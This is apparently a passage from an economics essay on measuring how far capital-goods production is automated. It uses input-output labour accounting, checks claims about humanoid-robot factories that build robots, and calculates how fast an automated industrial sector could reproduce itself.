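| 80% in machine building | 0.188 | 0.274 | 0.601 | 40% |
| All in machine building | 0.118 | 0.265 | 0.591 | 25% |
| 80% in machine building and in materials | 0.094 | 0.062 | 0.528 | 20% |
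| All in consumer goods | 0.471 | 0.309 | 0.140 | 100% |

If machine plants had no workers, a quarter of the human labour that goes into new capital goods would remain. Automating 80 per cent of the work in both machine building and materials production would remove more labour than that, although people would still work in every plant.

Fully automating the consumer-goods factories leaves the labour figure for machines unchanged at 0.471 hours. But it would remove 78 per cent of all working hours in an economy that made only consumer goods and the equipment needed to keep making them.

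The table overstates the labour saved by automation because it assumes that making the robots that replace workers takes no labour. Suppose instead that wear on the robots in the machine plants uses up an extra 0.1 machine for every machine built. Embodied labour then falls to 0.213 hours rather than 0.188, a drop of 55 per cent instead of 60. *D* includes this offset automatically, whereas a count of the jobs that robots have taken over would miss it.

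### Tasks, costs and hours

People often describe how automated an industry is by the share of its tasks that machines perform. This share is hard to measure because there is no official list of tasks, and splitting one task into three changes the result. Tasks also differ in length. If a machine shop automates 16 of its 20 tasks, and those 16 took 320 of its 1,000 labour hours, it has automated 80 per cent of its tasks, but 68 per cent of the labour hours remain.

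Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimated the share of tasks that machines perform in several American industries by asking ChatGPT. They call this the "weak link" in their results so far and warn that the numbers may change. To get from tasks to labour, they also have to assume that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task that people still do. This is plausible, since firms have most to gain from automating expensive work, but a measure based on hours does not need the assumption.

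Cost shares are easier to obtain because companies keep accounts, but they are also more misleading. Suppose a robot costs $100 to make, with $50 going to labour and $50 to machines. If each cost later falls to $10, labour's share is still 50 per cent, even though at an unchanged wage the hours worked have fallen by 80 per cent.

This outcome is likely because better methods of making machines reduce the cost of machines as well as the cost of labour. In the three-industry economy, with a wage of one per hour and no profits, each product's price equals its embodied hours, and the machine builders' wages make up 64 per cent of the price of a machine. If the makers of machines and materials both automate 80 per cent of their work, the price falls by 80 per cent and those wages are still 64 per cent of it.

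American computer makers show the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that labour's share of income in computer and electronic products averaged 59 per cent between 1987 and 2017, not far below the 65 per cent average for American business as a whole since 1950. Over those 30 years, the industry's output per combined unit of labour and capital rose by 12.8 per cent a year. The share of business income that pays for computers is just as poor a guide to their spread. It rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 per cent, even though the amount of computing power grew enormously.

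Labour's share of costs can also fall when nothing in the factory has changed. If labour and machines each cost $50 and wages then halve, labour's share drops from 50 to 33 per cent, even though people work the same hours.

Measuring hours per unit against a base year avoids these problems. The measure has to be per unit because total hours also fall when output falls. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, hours fell in 53 of 86 American manufacturing industries between 2019 and 2024, but output fell in more than three-quarters of the 86, so the drop in hours is poor evidence of automation.

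### What the base year decides

The residual labour share is 100 per cent in the base year by definition, however much automation had already taken place. Brondino and colleagues cite historical estimates for cotton spinning that show how much this matters. Indian hand spinners in the eighteenth century took more than 50,000 hours to process 100 pounds of cotton. English workers took 2,000 hours in 1780, with the spinning machine known as Crompton's mule, and 300 hours by 1795, when engines helped to drive it. With 1780 as the base year, the residual share in 1795 is 15 per cent. With Indian hand spinning as the base, it is 0.6 per cent, so the automated fraction is above 99 per cent, in an industry famous for its crowds of mill hands. (These are spinners' hours only, without suppliers, but embodied labour would behave in the same way.)

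A rule that dates the onset from when the fraction nears 100 per cent can therefore be met without any robots if the base year is old enough. Wirkierman (2022), in *Productivity homogenisation trends of six advanced industrial economies*, estimates that final output per hour of direct and indirect labour in the United States grew by about 1.55 per cent a year from 1995 to 2015. The figure covers consumption goods and services rather than capital goods, but at that rate hours per unit would take about 190 years to fall by 95 per cent. With a base year in the 2020s, ordinary progress would not trigger the rule for several generations.

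Publishing the residual share of human labour is also better than publishing the automated fraction. A rise in that fraction from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it means that four-fifths of the remaining human hours have gone.

### A published estimate

Few people have calculated embodied labour specifically for capital goods, but economists who study the effects of plant closures need almost the same numbers. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, publishes such estimates for 179 industries in *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*. They show how many jobs a million dollars of final demand for an industry's output supports in that industry and at its suppliers, including suppliers of replacement equipment.

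| Product | Jobs in the industry, per $1 million | Jobs at suppliers, per $1 million | Suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 5.45 | 4.80 | 47% |
| Metalworking machinery | 4.36 | 4.70 | 52% |
| Electrical equipment | 3.35 | 3.94 | 54% |
| Industrial machinery | 2.83 | 4.38 | 61% |
| Semiconductors and other components | 2.96 | 2.75 | 48% |
| Engines, turbines and power transmission | 1.75 | 4.83 | 73% |
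| Motor vehicles | 0.50 | 4.71 | 90% |

Car plants are the best-known users of industrial robots, but workers in vehicle assembly plants account for only a tenth of the labour needed to make a vehicle. Fully automating those plants would leave the other nine-tenths.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the labour needed for capital goods as a whole. The institute assumes that 40 per cent of spending on new capital goes to construction and 60 per cent to equipment. If industrial machinery stands in for all equipment, producing a million dollars of new capital goods takes about 8.4 jobs, or about 17 hours per $1,000 at 2,000 hours a year per job. Roughly a quarter of those jobs are in construction, a fifth are in machinery plants, and more than half are at suppliers. On these numbers, if robots took over every job in the machinery plants, the residual labour share would fall only to about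 80 per cent.

The estimate is some years old and has several weaknesses for this purpose. It counts jobs rather than hours, so a part-time job counts the same as one with heavy overtime. It measures wear by capital's share of income, which includes profits and so exaggerates how much equipment needs replacing. On the other hand, it takes the labour in the replacements from an official table that ignores wear, so it leaves out the equipment that wears out in making them. The institute's larger totals are unsuitable here because they include "induced" jobs, such as those of waiters who serve the machinists, and the self-reproducing core excludes what workers consume.

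### Official tables and their delays

The official table behind that estimate is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*, which gives the jobs that a million dollars of each industry's output generates across the economy. The bureau withdrew all of these tables on 6 February 2026 after finding errors in the underlying data, and promised new ones with its next employment projections, which came out on 27 August 2026. Anyone using an older copy should check it against the corrected version.

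An analyst can also build the measure from separate data on purchases and labour. For purchases, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a detailed table covering about 400 industries, but only for every fifth year, and researchers in 2026 were still using the one for 2017. The *Input-output matrix* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) provides yearly tables derived from BEA data, and the version posted in September 2023 ran to 2022. Labour figures arrive much sooner. By August 2026, the BLS had employment and output by industry for 2025.

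These delays are tolerable while industry changes slowly. If the core doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in the five years between detailed tables. Combining new data on hours worked with old data on purchases helps, but not enough. Firms that replace workers with robots buy more robots, chips and electricity, and a table from before the change doesn't include those extra purchases.

Data on equipment are the weakest part of the measurement. The BEA's fixed-asset accounts give the stock of equipment and buildings for only about 70 industries, so a single average may cover both robot makers and air-conditioner makers. Most input-output tables also show which industry produced new machines but not which industry bought them. The FIGARO tables from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, cover 64 industries in 46 countries by a single method, but Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic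 Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, needed a ratio from another source to convert the tables' investment figures into a capital stock. Economists have published investment-network tables that estimate who buys equipment from whom, and Wirkierman made similar estimates for 27 industries in six countries by fitting a grid of purchases to known row and column totals. Such grids are consistent with the official totals, but many individual entries are informed guesses.

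Wirkierman also explains why depreciation from company accounts is the wrong measure of wear. Depreciation spreads a machine's cost over several years on a balance sheet, while replacement happens when the machine is scrapped. The two agree only in an economy that does not grow. Counting actual replacements also understates wear when growth is fast. Suppose every machine lasts exactly ten years. A tenth of the stock retires each year if purchases have been constant, but only about one machine in a thousand does if purchases have doubled every year for a decade. Measured wear would then be close to zero, and embodied labour would appear to fall just because the equipment was new.

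His own measure, by contrast, includes the labour that goes into expanding capacity as well as replacing it, which suits a study of economic growth. In an industrial explosion, however, it would rise as growth accelerated, even if production methods stayed the same. Dividing the equipment in use by its normal service life avoids both distortions.

### Imports, quality and outsourced work

Moving work abroad can look like automation when only domestic hours are counted. If the machine builders in the three-industry economy start to import all their materials, the measured embodied labour of a machine falls from 0.471 hours to 0.333, or by 29 per cent, even though no work has been automated.

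Brondino and colleagues describe two other ways to handle imports. One treats imported inputs as if domestic plants had made them, which leaves the figure in the example at 0.471 hours. The other uses tables that link several countries and counts the hours actually worked abroad. If the foreign plants use the same machines and materials but twice the labour, the worldwide figure is 0.588 hours, a rise of 25 per cent. The same event is therefore a large gain, no change or a large loss, depending on the method. Only the worldwide count is suitable here, because the core has to cover the whole world or a bloc that imports few capital goods. Brondino and colleagues also develop a fourth method, from a suggestion of Pasinetti's, which counts the domestic labour in the exports that pay for the imports. It suits a study of one country's productivity, but the exports could be films or wheat, so the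 labour it counts may have no part in making capital goods.

Published tables are becoming less useful for the worldwide count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2017 *Employment Requirements Matrix* came in a domestic version and an unrestricted one, but by 2026 only domestic tables were listed. International tables have larger gaps than American ones. Wirkierman could not include China because he lacked detailed figures on investment, prices and hours. The six countries he covered had half of the world's industrial robots in 2015, but a measure of the labour in new machinery that leaves out China today omits one of the largest makers of that machinery.

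Even with perfect data, statisticians would have to choose a unit of output. Most tables measure output in money, so if the price of machine tools rises by 25 per cent and methods stay the same, hours per million dollars fall by 20 per cent. Statisticians correct for inflation with price indices, but then they have to decide how much of a price change reflects a better product. Suppose a new lathe takes the same 1,000 hours to build as the old one and cuts twice as fast. Embodied labour per lathe is unchanged, but it has halved per unit of cutting capacity. Capacity is the better unit for a study of industrial growth, since one fast lathe can equip a workshop that used to need two. But it can mislead for products such as chips, where quality improves so quickly that hours per unit of computing can fall by 95 per cent while the same number of people work in each chip plant. Publishing hours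 per machine alongside hours per unit of capacity would show how much of a fall came from better products and how much from less labour per machine.

Some of the labour is also recorded under other industries. If a robot factory with 200 employees outsources its maintenance and 50 of them move to the outside firm, the factory's direct labour falls by a quarter. Official statistics then count those 50 people in the repair industry, just as they count temporary assembly workers in employment services and head-office staff in the management of companies. The formula adds their hours back through the purchases in *A*, which is one of its main advantages over figures for a single plant. But it uses the average hours per dollar for each service industry, so the figure is the same for an engineering firm that designs chip plants as for one that inspects houses.

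Official tables also average across different goods. None of the 179 industries in the Economic Policy Institute's list consists of robot makers alone, and all construction is a single industry, so a factory is assigned the same labour per dollar as a house. If a robot maker that produced 5 per cent of its industry's output eliminated its entire workforce, the industry's average labour per dollar would fall by only about 5 per cent. The tables are therefore a good measure of how much labour the economy still needs, but a breakthrough in a few plants would be hard to see in them.

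All of these errors matter more as the residual share falls. Suppose the tables miss some engineers and remote operators whose work amounts to 3 per cent of base-year hours. That hardly matters today, but if the true residual share were 5 per cent and those people were still at work, the tables would show about 2 per cent. A statistical office can reduce the problem by measuring the remaining jobs directly instead of relying on averages.

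### A specification for a statistical office

An office that wanted to publish the residual labour share could proceed as follows.

1. **Boundary.** Include every country that makes capital goods or supplies their makers. Where a country has no usable data, publish the share of new capital goods that depends on it, and calculate the result with a low and a high assumption about its hours.

2. **Basket.** Pick a recent base year and fix a list of new capital goods in that year's proportions, including factory buildings, power plants, machine tools, robots, chip-making equipment and the software that runs them. Describe each item by what it can do, such as a robot arm that lifts 10 kilograms or a power plant that delivers 100 megawatts.

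3. **Purchases.** Build *A* from tables that link countries, in constant prices. Split robots, chip-making equipment and factory construction from their parent industries, using surveys of the firms that make them.

4. **Wear.** Build *D* by dividing the equipment that each industry needs at normal output by its service life in years. Use the same service lives whether industry is growing or shrinking, and change them only on evidence that machines last longer or break sooner. Include software and the public roads and power lines that the plants depend on.

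5. **Hours.** Count the hours of everyone who works, including temporary staff, remote operators, managers and the self-employed, who made up 9.8 million of the 170.3 million jobs in the American figures for 2025. Average the hours over booms and slumps, since firms keep idle workers on the payroll when orders fall.

6. **Calculation.** Solve *v* = *l*(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹ for the current year and the base year. If *bᵢ* is the quantity of item *i* in the basket, the residual labour share is the sum of *bᵢvᵢ* at current hours divided by the same sum at base-year hours.

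7. **Publication.** Give the hours for each item as well as the overall share, and break down the remaining hours by industry, country and occupation. Update the hours every quarter and the two matrices at least once a year.

8. **Plant checks.** Each year, choose a random sample of items from the basket and send auditors to the plants that make them and to their largest suppliers. Have them record who worked on each item, for how long and for which employer. When the auditors' total differs from the calculated one, publish both.

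## Checking factories where robots are said to build robots

Until auditors count the hours in robot plants, outsiders must rely mostly on company announcements and on news reports that repeat them. In 2026 several makers of humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places designed for people, announced factories where robots help build robots. Six questions help in judging how much such an announcement means.

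1. Which stages do machines carry out? Making parts, moving them around the plant, assembling them and testing the result are different jobs, and carrying boxes to a line is much easier to automate than fitting a wrist together.
2. If the company gives a percentage, what is it a percentage of? Steps, hours and costs can give very different figures for the same line.
3. Who makes the motors, batteries, chips and reducers (the gearboxes that slow a motor down and increase its turning force)?
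4. Who designed and built the line, and who repairs it?
5. Is the output figure a count of finished robots, or the number that the plant could make if everything went well?
6. What will the finished robots do? A robot that works in a foundry adds to the capacity to make more robots, while one that greets customers does not.

### Eighty per cent of the core processes

In September 2026 the Chinese electric car maker XPeng launched a production line for a humanoid robot called IRON. At the launch, one robot completed automated final assembly and walked off the line, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). XPeng said that more than 80 per cent of the line's "core manufacturing processes" were automated. It also said that nobody had to start the robot up, according to Business Today's *A factory run by robots?* (2026).

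Neither report explains which processes count as core. Suppose a line has 50 processes and the company calls 30 of them core. If machines do 25 of those 30 and people do the rest, the company can truthfully announce that it has automated 83 per cent of its core processes, although people do half of all the processes on the line. The machines' share of working hours could differ from both figures.

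The percentage also covers only the assembly line, which usually accounts for much less of a product's embodied labour than machine building did in the three-industry example. There, automating 80 per cent of the machine builders' hours cut the embodied labour of a machine by 60 per cent. If IRON's line accounts for a tenth of the labour in each robot, as assembly plants do for cars, automating 80 per cent of the line's hours would cut the robot's embodied labour by 8 per cent.

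By late November, XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, was describing a "fully automated assembly line", according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). The article mentions no new equipment that would explain the change from 80 per cent. He also said that the first IRON had passed production validation and that mass production of the hardware would begin in January 2027. In September the company had promised mass production by the end of 2026.

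The 80 per cent leaves out the human labour that went into developing the robot. According to the same report, nearly 10,000 hardware, software and production staff from XPeng's car division were supporting that work. If each of them spent a tenth of a 2,000-hour working year on it, the total would be 2 million hours, or 200 hours per robot over the first 10,000 robots. Most of this is presumably one-off work, so the hours per robot will fall if XPeng sells many robots and doesn't redesign them often.

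None of XPeng's early plans for IRON involves building robots. TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) describes its first job as trainee sales assistant in XPeng's Chinese showrooms. Other early plans include guiding visitors, inspections and handling small items. He conceded that IRON's hands were at an early stage of development and that the robot was best suited to stable, repetitive tasks.

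### Robots that carry and people who assemble

UBTECH, another Chinese company, opened a humanoid factory in the southern city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Global Times' *Robots building robots* relays a company statement that the plant was truly achieving the manufacturing model named in the article's title. According to the statement, UBTECH's own Cruzr robots load, unload, stack and move materials, while final assembly uses robot arms that can work safely beside people, driverless carts, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. Such manipulators typically take the weight of a part while a worker guides it into place.

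That list of equipment suggests that people do much of the final assembly, and other reports confirm it. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) says the robots work alongside human staff. *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, says people and specialised machines still do much of the precision assembly. MixNews, a Latvian site, notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own. A Cruzr that brings parts to the line has not reached even Phase A of the 1980 NASA programme, which required a robot to assemble its own duplicate.

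The division of labour is similar at 1X, which makes a household robot called NEO in Hayward, California. Oitzman (2026), in *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility*, reports that early NEOs stock parts and help with logistics inside the factory. Humanoid Guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise*, which relies on another site's account of a factory tour, reports that they carry bins of gears and pulleys while workers fit the covers and soft suits. The same article reports a workforce of more than 200.

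Figure, also in California, planned similar work for its humanoids. When the company introduced its BotQ factory in March 2025, it expected them to start on the line later that year, perhaps moving goods between stations, according to The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025). The automation Figure described in detail was more conventional. One machine greased gearboxes more accurately than a person with a grease gun, and another tested battery cells and loaded them into packs.

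Tightening screws is one reason assembly is harder to automate than transport. The Vietnamese article *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* reports that a humanoid has more than 2,000 screws and that robot arms help workers tighten them at Liuzhou. The Japanese robot maker Yaskawa uses AI robots to assemble other AI robots at a factory that entered full operation in July 2026. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* reports that letting the robots retry a failed screw raised their success rate from 99 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. On a machine with 2,000 screws, a 99 per cent success rate would leave 20 failures, compared with two at 99.9 per cent. At one robot every ten minutes, people would have to fix 120 screws an hour at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one.

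### Motors, moulds and the line itself

Among the new humanoid plants, 1X's has the most detailed account of making its own parts. Automated equipment winds copper coils for the motors, and other areas of the plant make tendons, hands and battery packs. Making these parts in-house raises the company's material closure, but it reduces the labour needed to make a motor only if 1X's machines need fewer people than the motor supplier's did. The hardest part to make, the Nvidia board in the NEO robot's computer, still comes from an outside supplier.

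Figure designed nearly all of its robot itself because no mature suppliers of humanoid parts existed, but it gets some of the parts from outside vendors. Its own work concentrates on assembling actuators (the motorised joints), hands and batteries. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026) reports that Figure had approved hundreds of suppliers by April 2026.

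The company also changed how its parts are made. Some that used to take more than a week on a computer-controlled machine tool now come out of a steel mould in under 20 seconds. This saves production time, but making the mould also takes labour. If it takes 500 hours and the mould produces 100,000 parts, that adds 18 seconds of labour to each part. If the robot sells badly and the mould produces only 1,000 parts, it adds half an hour to each.

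UBTECH depends heavily on other factories. Its vice president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that without China's supply chain it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce complex components at a competitive cost. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors among the parts that supply chain provides. XPeng uses three of its own Turing chips in each IRON, but a car maker's "own" chip is normally one that it designed and a specialist plant manufactures.

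People also created the lines. The German engineering company Siemens supplied UBTECH with simulation software for building a digital copy of the workshop, so that engineers could find faults before installing anything. The two companies also jointly developed the production scheduling system. XPeng says it built its line from scratch, and Figure's engineers divided the assembly into stations, chose the tools and designed the fixtures that hold parts in place. There is no mention in these accounts of robots installing or repairing a line.

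### Capacity and production

A plant's stated capacity is the output it was designed to reach. Multiplying the yearly capacity by the interval between finished robots gives the hours the plant would have to run each year, which is a quick check on whether the two figures are consistent.

| Plant | Interval between robots | Stated capacity per year | Running hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 10 minutes | 10,000 | 1,667 |
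| Leju and Dongfang Precision, Foshan | 30 minutes | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Figure, BotQ | 1 hour | 12,000 | 12,000 |

The Foshan line opened in March 2026, with Leju Robotics designing the robots and Dongfang Precision making them. Fox News reports that the line has 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps, and that its output is more than 50 per cent above that of older methods, but gives no figure for the share of work that machines do. Liuzhou's ten-minute production interval is a third of Foshan's, yet the two plants have the same yearly capacity. At that interval, Liuzhou could meet its target by running for less than seven hours a day, 250 days a year, which would leave it idle for four-fifths of the time.

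In April 2026 Figure said that it had gone from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and that it had delivered more than 350 of the current model. One an hour is at most 8,760 a year, which is less than the 12,000 Figure gave as the capacity of its first line. Reaching 12,000 would take one robot every 44 minutes, day and night. The two numbers date from different times, and the capacity was a projection. At one an hour, 350 robots take just over two weeks, so the line had probably not been running at that rate for long. Its end-of-line yield was a little over 80 per cent, so nearly one robot in five failed the final inspection.

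Figure has published a count of finished robots, which is better evidence than a design target. Reports on the opening of UBTECH's Liuzhou plant give only its planned capacity. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened, but only 921 were full-size models. The plant mainly makes the full-size Walker S and Cruzr, and its capacity is more than five times the annual rate of full-size sales. How close it runs to capacity will depend on orders as much as on engineering.

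The difference between a plant's capacity and its actual output also affects estimates of labour. If 1X's 200 employees each work 2,000 hours a year and the plant reaches its target of 10,000 robots, each robot takes 40 hours of labour inside the plant. If the plant makes only 1,000 robots with the same machines, each takes 400 hours. In May 2026 the Hayward line was supplying 1X's own research and home tests. Dividing a plant's staff by its capacity would make a new factory look far more automated than it is.

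None of these plants is large by the robot industry's standards. China produced 98,677 industrial robots in July 2026, most of them more conventional types, so Liuzhou's planned annual output would equal about three days of national production.

### FANUC since 1981

Robots have been making robots commercially for more than four decades. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and electronic controllers for machine tools, completed its Fuji Factory in 1980, according to the chronology on its website. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) dates the start of robot production there to January 1981. The company planned to employ 100 supervisory staff in the first year and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the number an ordinary machine factory with the same output would need.

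The plant was "unmanned", as people called it, only during some shifts. A May 1981 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past quotes a company spokesman as saying that staff were there for eight hours a day and that one employee watched the robots on video the rest of the time. In August 1983 The Christian Science Monitor reported that the factory ran around the clock, "at times with only one person on the factory floor". A photograph of the empty factory at night would not have shown that about a hundred people were on the payroll.

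The early output figures conflict. The 1981 report gives 350 robots a month, but according to the 1983 report, FANUC was about to double its monthly output to about 185, which implies that it had been making about 90. The 1981 figure may have been a capacity or a target. FANUC was also extending the method to components. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) describes a new factory where many robots assembled motors.

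According to Freitas and Merkle, the first unmanned plant failed economically and eventually shut down, and FANUC revived the idea in April 1998. In the new plant, a two-armed robot with a camera system and force sensors assembled smaller robots, while another area assembled larger ones. Freitas and Merkle call these robots effectively self-replicating, "given parts". FANUC's own *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* is more modest, describing a factory for controller cabinets, which opened in 2000, as the company's first attempt at full automation.

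FANUC's robots are widely said to build 50 robots a day and to be able to run unattended for 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) gives this only as "one estimate". Slashdot's *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots*, which summarises a 2017 Bloomberg article, offers better evidence. It reports that about 80 per cent of FANUC's assembly work is automated. Nine years later, XPeng announced almost the same percentage for a line that had not yet begun mass production.

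Parts production is more automated than assembly. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant, making robot components since September 2018, where machines do everything from receiving raw workpieces to inspecting finished parts, and a conveyor carries the parts to the robot factory next door. A company press release, FANUC (2021), overstates this by referring to "fully automated factories" for robots, controllers and machine tools. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, however, describes workers and robot arms jointly assembling machine-tool spindles and the heavy parts of injection-moulding machines. Its entry for the robot factory mentions automatic transport and testing but not who or what assembles the robots. It lists no plant for chips or bearings.

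*More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a visit to FANUC with a group of customers. The site had more than 2,700 robots in 20 factories, and a lone worker with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment drew the whole crowd's attention. FANUC still expects to need people when it expands. In March 2026, FANUC America (2026) announced a $90 million building in Michigan with space for robot manufacturing, which it expected to add 225 jobs.

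### Why ten minutes is not a doubling time

The Liuzhou plant is meant to finish a robot every ten minutes, but each robot spends much longer than that in the plant. As MixNews explains, many robots can be at different stages of assembly at once. The number in progress equals the time each robot spends in the plant divided by the interval between finished robots. UBTECH tests every robot for more than four hours, so at one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 must be under test at once. Fastening 2,000 screws at five seconds each would take one worker or arm, working alone, nearly three more hours. At Foshan, if each of the 24 assembly stages takes the full half hour, a robot spends 12 hours in assembly before the final inspections.

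The time between finished robots is different from the time it takes their number to double. At one robot every ten minutes, the Liuzhou line would produce 24 in four hours and another 24 in the next four, because the finished robots leave and the line stays the same size. If the number of robots doubled every ten minutes, one robot would become 64 within an hour and nearly 17 million within four hours, before the first had finished its tests. At 10,000 a year, the line's total would reach 10,000 after one year, 20,000 after two and 40,000 after four, so each doubling would take longer than the last.

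For output itself to keep doubling, people or robots have to build a second line, then two more, and expand the plants that make motors, chips and steel at the same pace. That takes far longer than ten minutes, even when people do the work and suppliers have spare capacity. Figure spent eight months developing its manufacturing process before it introduced BotQ, and another 13 months passed before it announced a rate of one robot an hour. A second line would be quicker because the design work is done, but it would still need a building, machines and moulds.

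FANUC shows that a company can use robots to make robots, and finish one every few minutes, without growing explosively. In July 2021 it was making about 8,000 robots a month and had capacity for 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Averaged over every hour of the month, that is one robot every five and a half minutes, about half of Liuzhou's planned interval. Measured from the 185 a month planned in 1983, however, output had doubled about once every seven years. Both demand and the ability to build robots limited that growth, so it doesn't show how fast a fully automated industry could expand.

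The table below sorts the claims for each plant. Some entries in the second column are based on the companies' own counts and demonstrations, which no independent audit has confirmed.

| Plant | What it has shown | What it has only claimed | Inputs from ordinary factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng, IRON line | One robot that completed final assembly and walked off the line | Over 80% of core processes automated, later a "fully automated" line; mass production from January 2027 | Metals and chips; makers of motors and reducers not named |
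| UBTECH, Liuzhou | A plant in operation, with robots moving materials beside human staff | 10,000 robots a year, one every ten minutes | Motors, gearboxes, bearings, batteries, electronics and sensors |
| Leju and Dongfang Precision, Foshan | A line with 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps | About 10,000 robots a year, one every half hour | Suppliers not named |
| 1X, Hayward | Automated motor winding and battery welding; robots carrying parts; over 200 staff | 10,000 robots a year, and over 100,000 a year by the end of 2027 | Nvidia computer boards, copper and steel |
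| Figure, BotQ | Over 350 robots delivered by April 2026; automated greasing and battery-cell testing | 12,000 robots a year; humanoids working on the line | Parts from hundreds of suppliers |
| FANUC, Japan | Four decades of robots helping to make robots; 750,000 robots built by 2021; machining that runs unattended on nights and weekends | "Fully automated factories" | Raw metal and, judging by its list of factories, chips and bearings |

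## Calculating how fast an automated capital-goods sector could copy itself

A group of factories could run without workers and still take decades to copy itself. For example, two countries might both have automated everything from the mine to the finished machine. Industry in the first might need a year to produce as much new equipment as it already has, while industry in the second needs 30 years because it takes far more equipment to produce the same output. So only the first country can grow explosively, even though the residual labour share is zero in both.

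Judging the onset therefore takes a second number, the reproduction rate, which is the fastest steady rate at which the self-reproducing core could grow if it reinvested all its output and needed no human labour. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it and also designed the self-copying machine in a sea of parts.

### Where each year's output goes

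The calculation uses the matrix *A*, which gives the materials used per unit of output, and the matrix *D*, which gives the equipment worn out per unit of output. It adds a third matrix, *B*, which gives the stock of equipment an industry needs to produce one unit a year. For the bearing plant described earlier, the entry for lathes is 20 per million bearings in *B* and two in *D*, since two lathes are replaced each year.

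Let *x* be a column listing the yearly output of every industry. If nobody consumes anything, industry can use its output as materials (*Ax*), as replacements for worn-out equipment (*Dx*) or as additions to the stock of equipment. When every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the stock *Bx* has to grow by *gBx* a year, so

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Both *g* and the proportions in *x* are unknown. Rearranging gives

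(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Bx* = (1/*g*)*x*.

The matrix in front of *x* on the left, *M* = (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B*, gives the total output all industries must produce to add a unit of capacity to each one. Solving the equation means finding a mix of outputs (an eigenvector) that *M* scales by some factor (its eigenvalue) without changing the proportions. If the industries all depend on one another, only one mix has a positive amount of everything. It belongs to the largest eigenvalue, and *g* is 1 divided by that eigenvalue.

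The three-industry economy shows how this works. Consumer goods drop out, because neither of the other industries needs them. The materials and wear per unit stay as they were, and suppose that making one machine a year requires 1.0 machine in place, while making one unit of materials a year requires 1.5. For every machine it builds, the economy has to produce 0.5 units of materials, including the materials that go into making materials. Replacing worn-out equipment takes 0.15 of each new machine, which leaves 0.85 for expansion. The stock behind that output is 1.0 machine in machine building and 0.75 in materials. Therefore

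*g* = 0.85 / 1.75 = 0.49 a year.

Because growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *g*, or 1.4 years. If both industries needed ten times as much equipment for the same output, with the same wear per unit, the doubling time would be 14 years, even though production would still need no workers.

To grow at this rate, the economy has to divide its new machines in fixed proportions. Of every 100 it builds, 15 replace worn-out ones, about 49 expand the machine plants and about 36 expand materials production. If it put all the other 85 into machine plants, it would soon run short of materials for building machines. An economy that starts with the wrong mix has to rebuild itself before every industry can grow at *g*. Binder thinks this would take the United States several years.

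### Longer hours and slower building

Running equipment for more hours raises output without new machines. If both industries in the example ran their plant for twice as many hours, each unit of yearly output would need half the stock, so *B* would halve. Materials per unit would not change. If machines wear out through use, wear per unit also stays the same, and *g* rises to 0.85/0.875 = 0.97, so the sector doubles in about eight and a half months. If they wear out through age, wear per unit halves too, and *g* rises to 1.06.

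Construction delays have the opposite effect. A machine that enters service six months after it leaves the factory has to come out of the smaller output of six months earlier. If *k* is the growth rate without delays and *τ* the delay in adding capacity, the actual rate solves

*g* = *ke*^(−*gτ*).

A six-month delay lowers the rate in the example from 0.49 to 0.40. It lowers the rate for the economy running double hours from 0.97 to 0.69, a proportionally larger loss. The faster an economy could grow, the more it gains from quicker building and the less it gains from more productive machines.

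### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the study behind his essay, solves the same equation for the American economy. It covers 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 input-output table and takes equipment stocks and wear from the official fixed-asset accounts. Those accounts leave out public roads, water systems and public power plants, so Binder adds them, raising the total stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. With free labour and plants running their current hours, he gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling in 1.1 years.

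To account for the cost of machine labour, Binder adds two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it works almost around the clock. The software that controls the robots and does the office work runs on servers. He assumes that each server costs $425,000, including the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 people. Replacing one manual worker therefore takes about $7,500 of robot and $3,300 of computing equipment, compared with average pay of about $70,000 a year. With these costs, the growth rate falls only to 0.56 a year. If robots cost ten times as much and the work takes ten times as much computing, it falls to 0.33 a year, and the sector doubles in 2.1 years.

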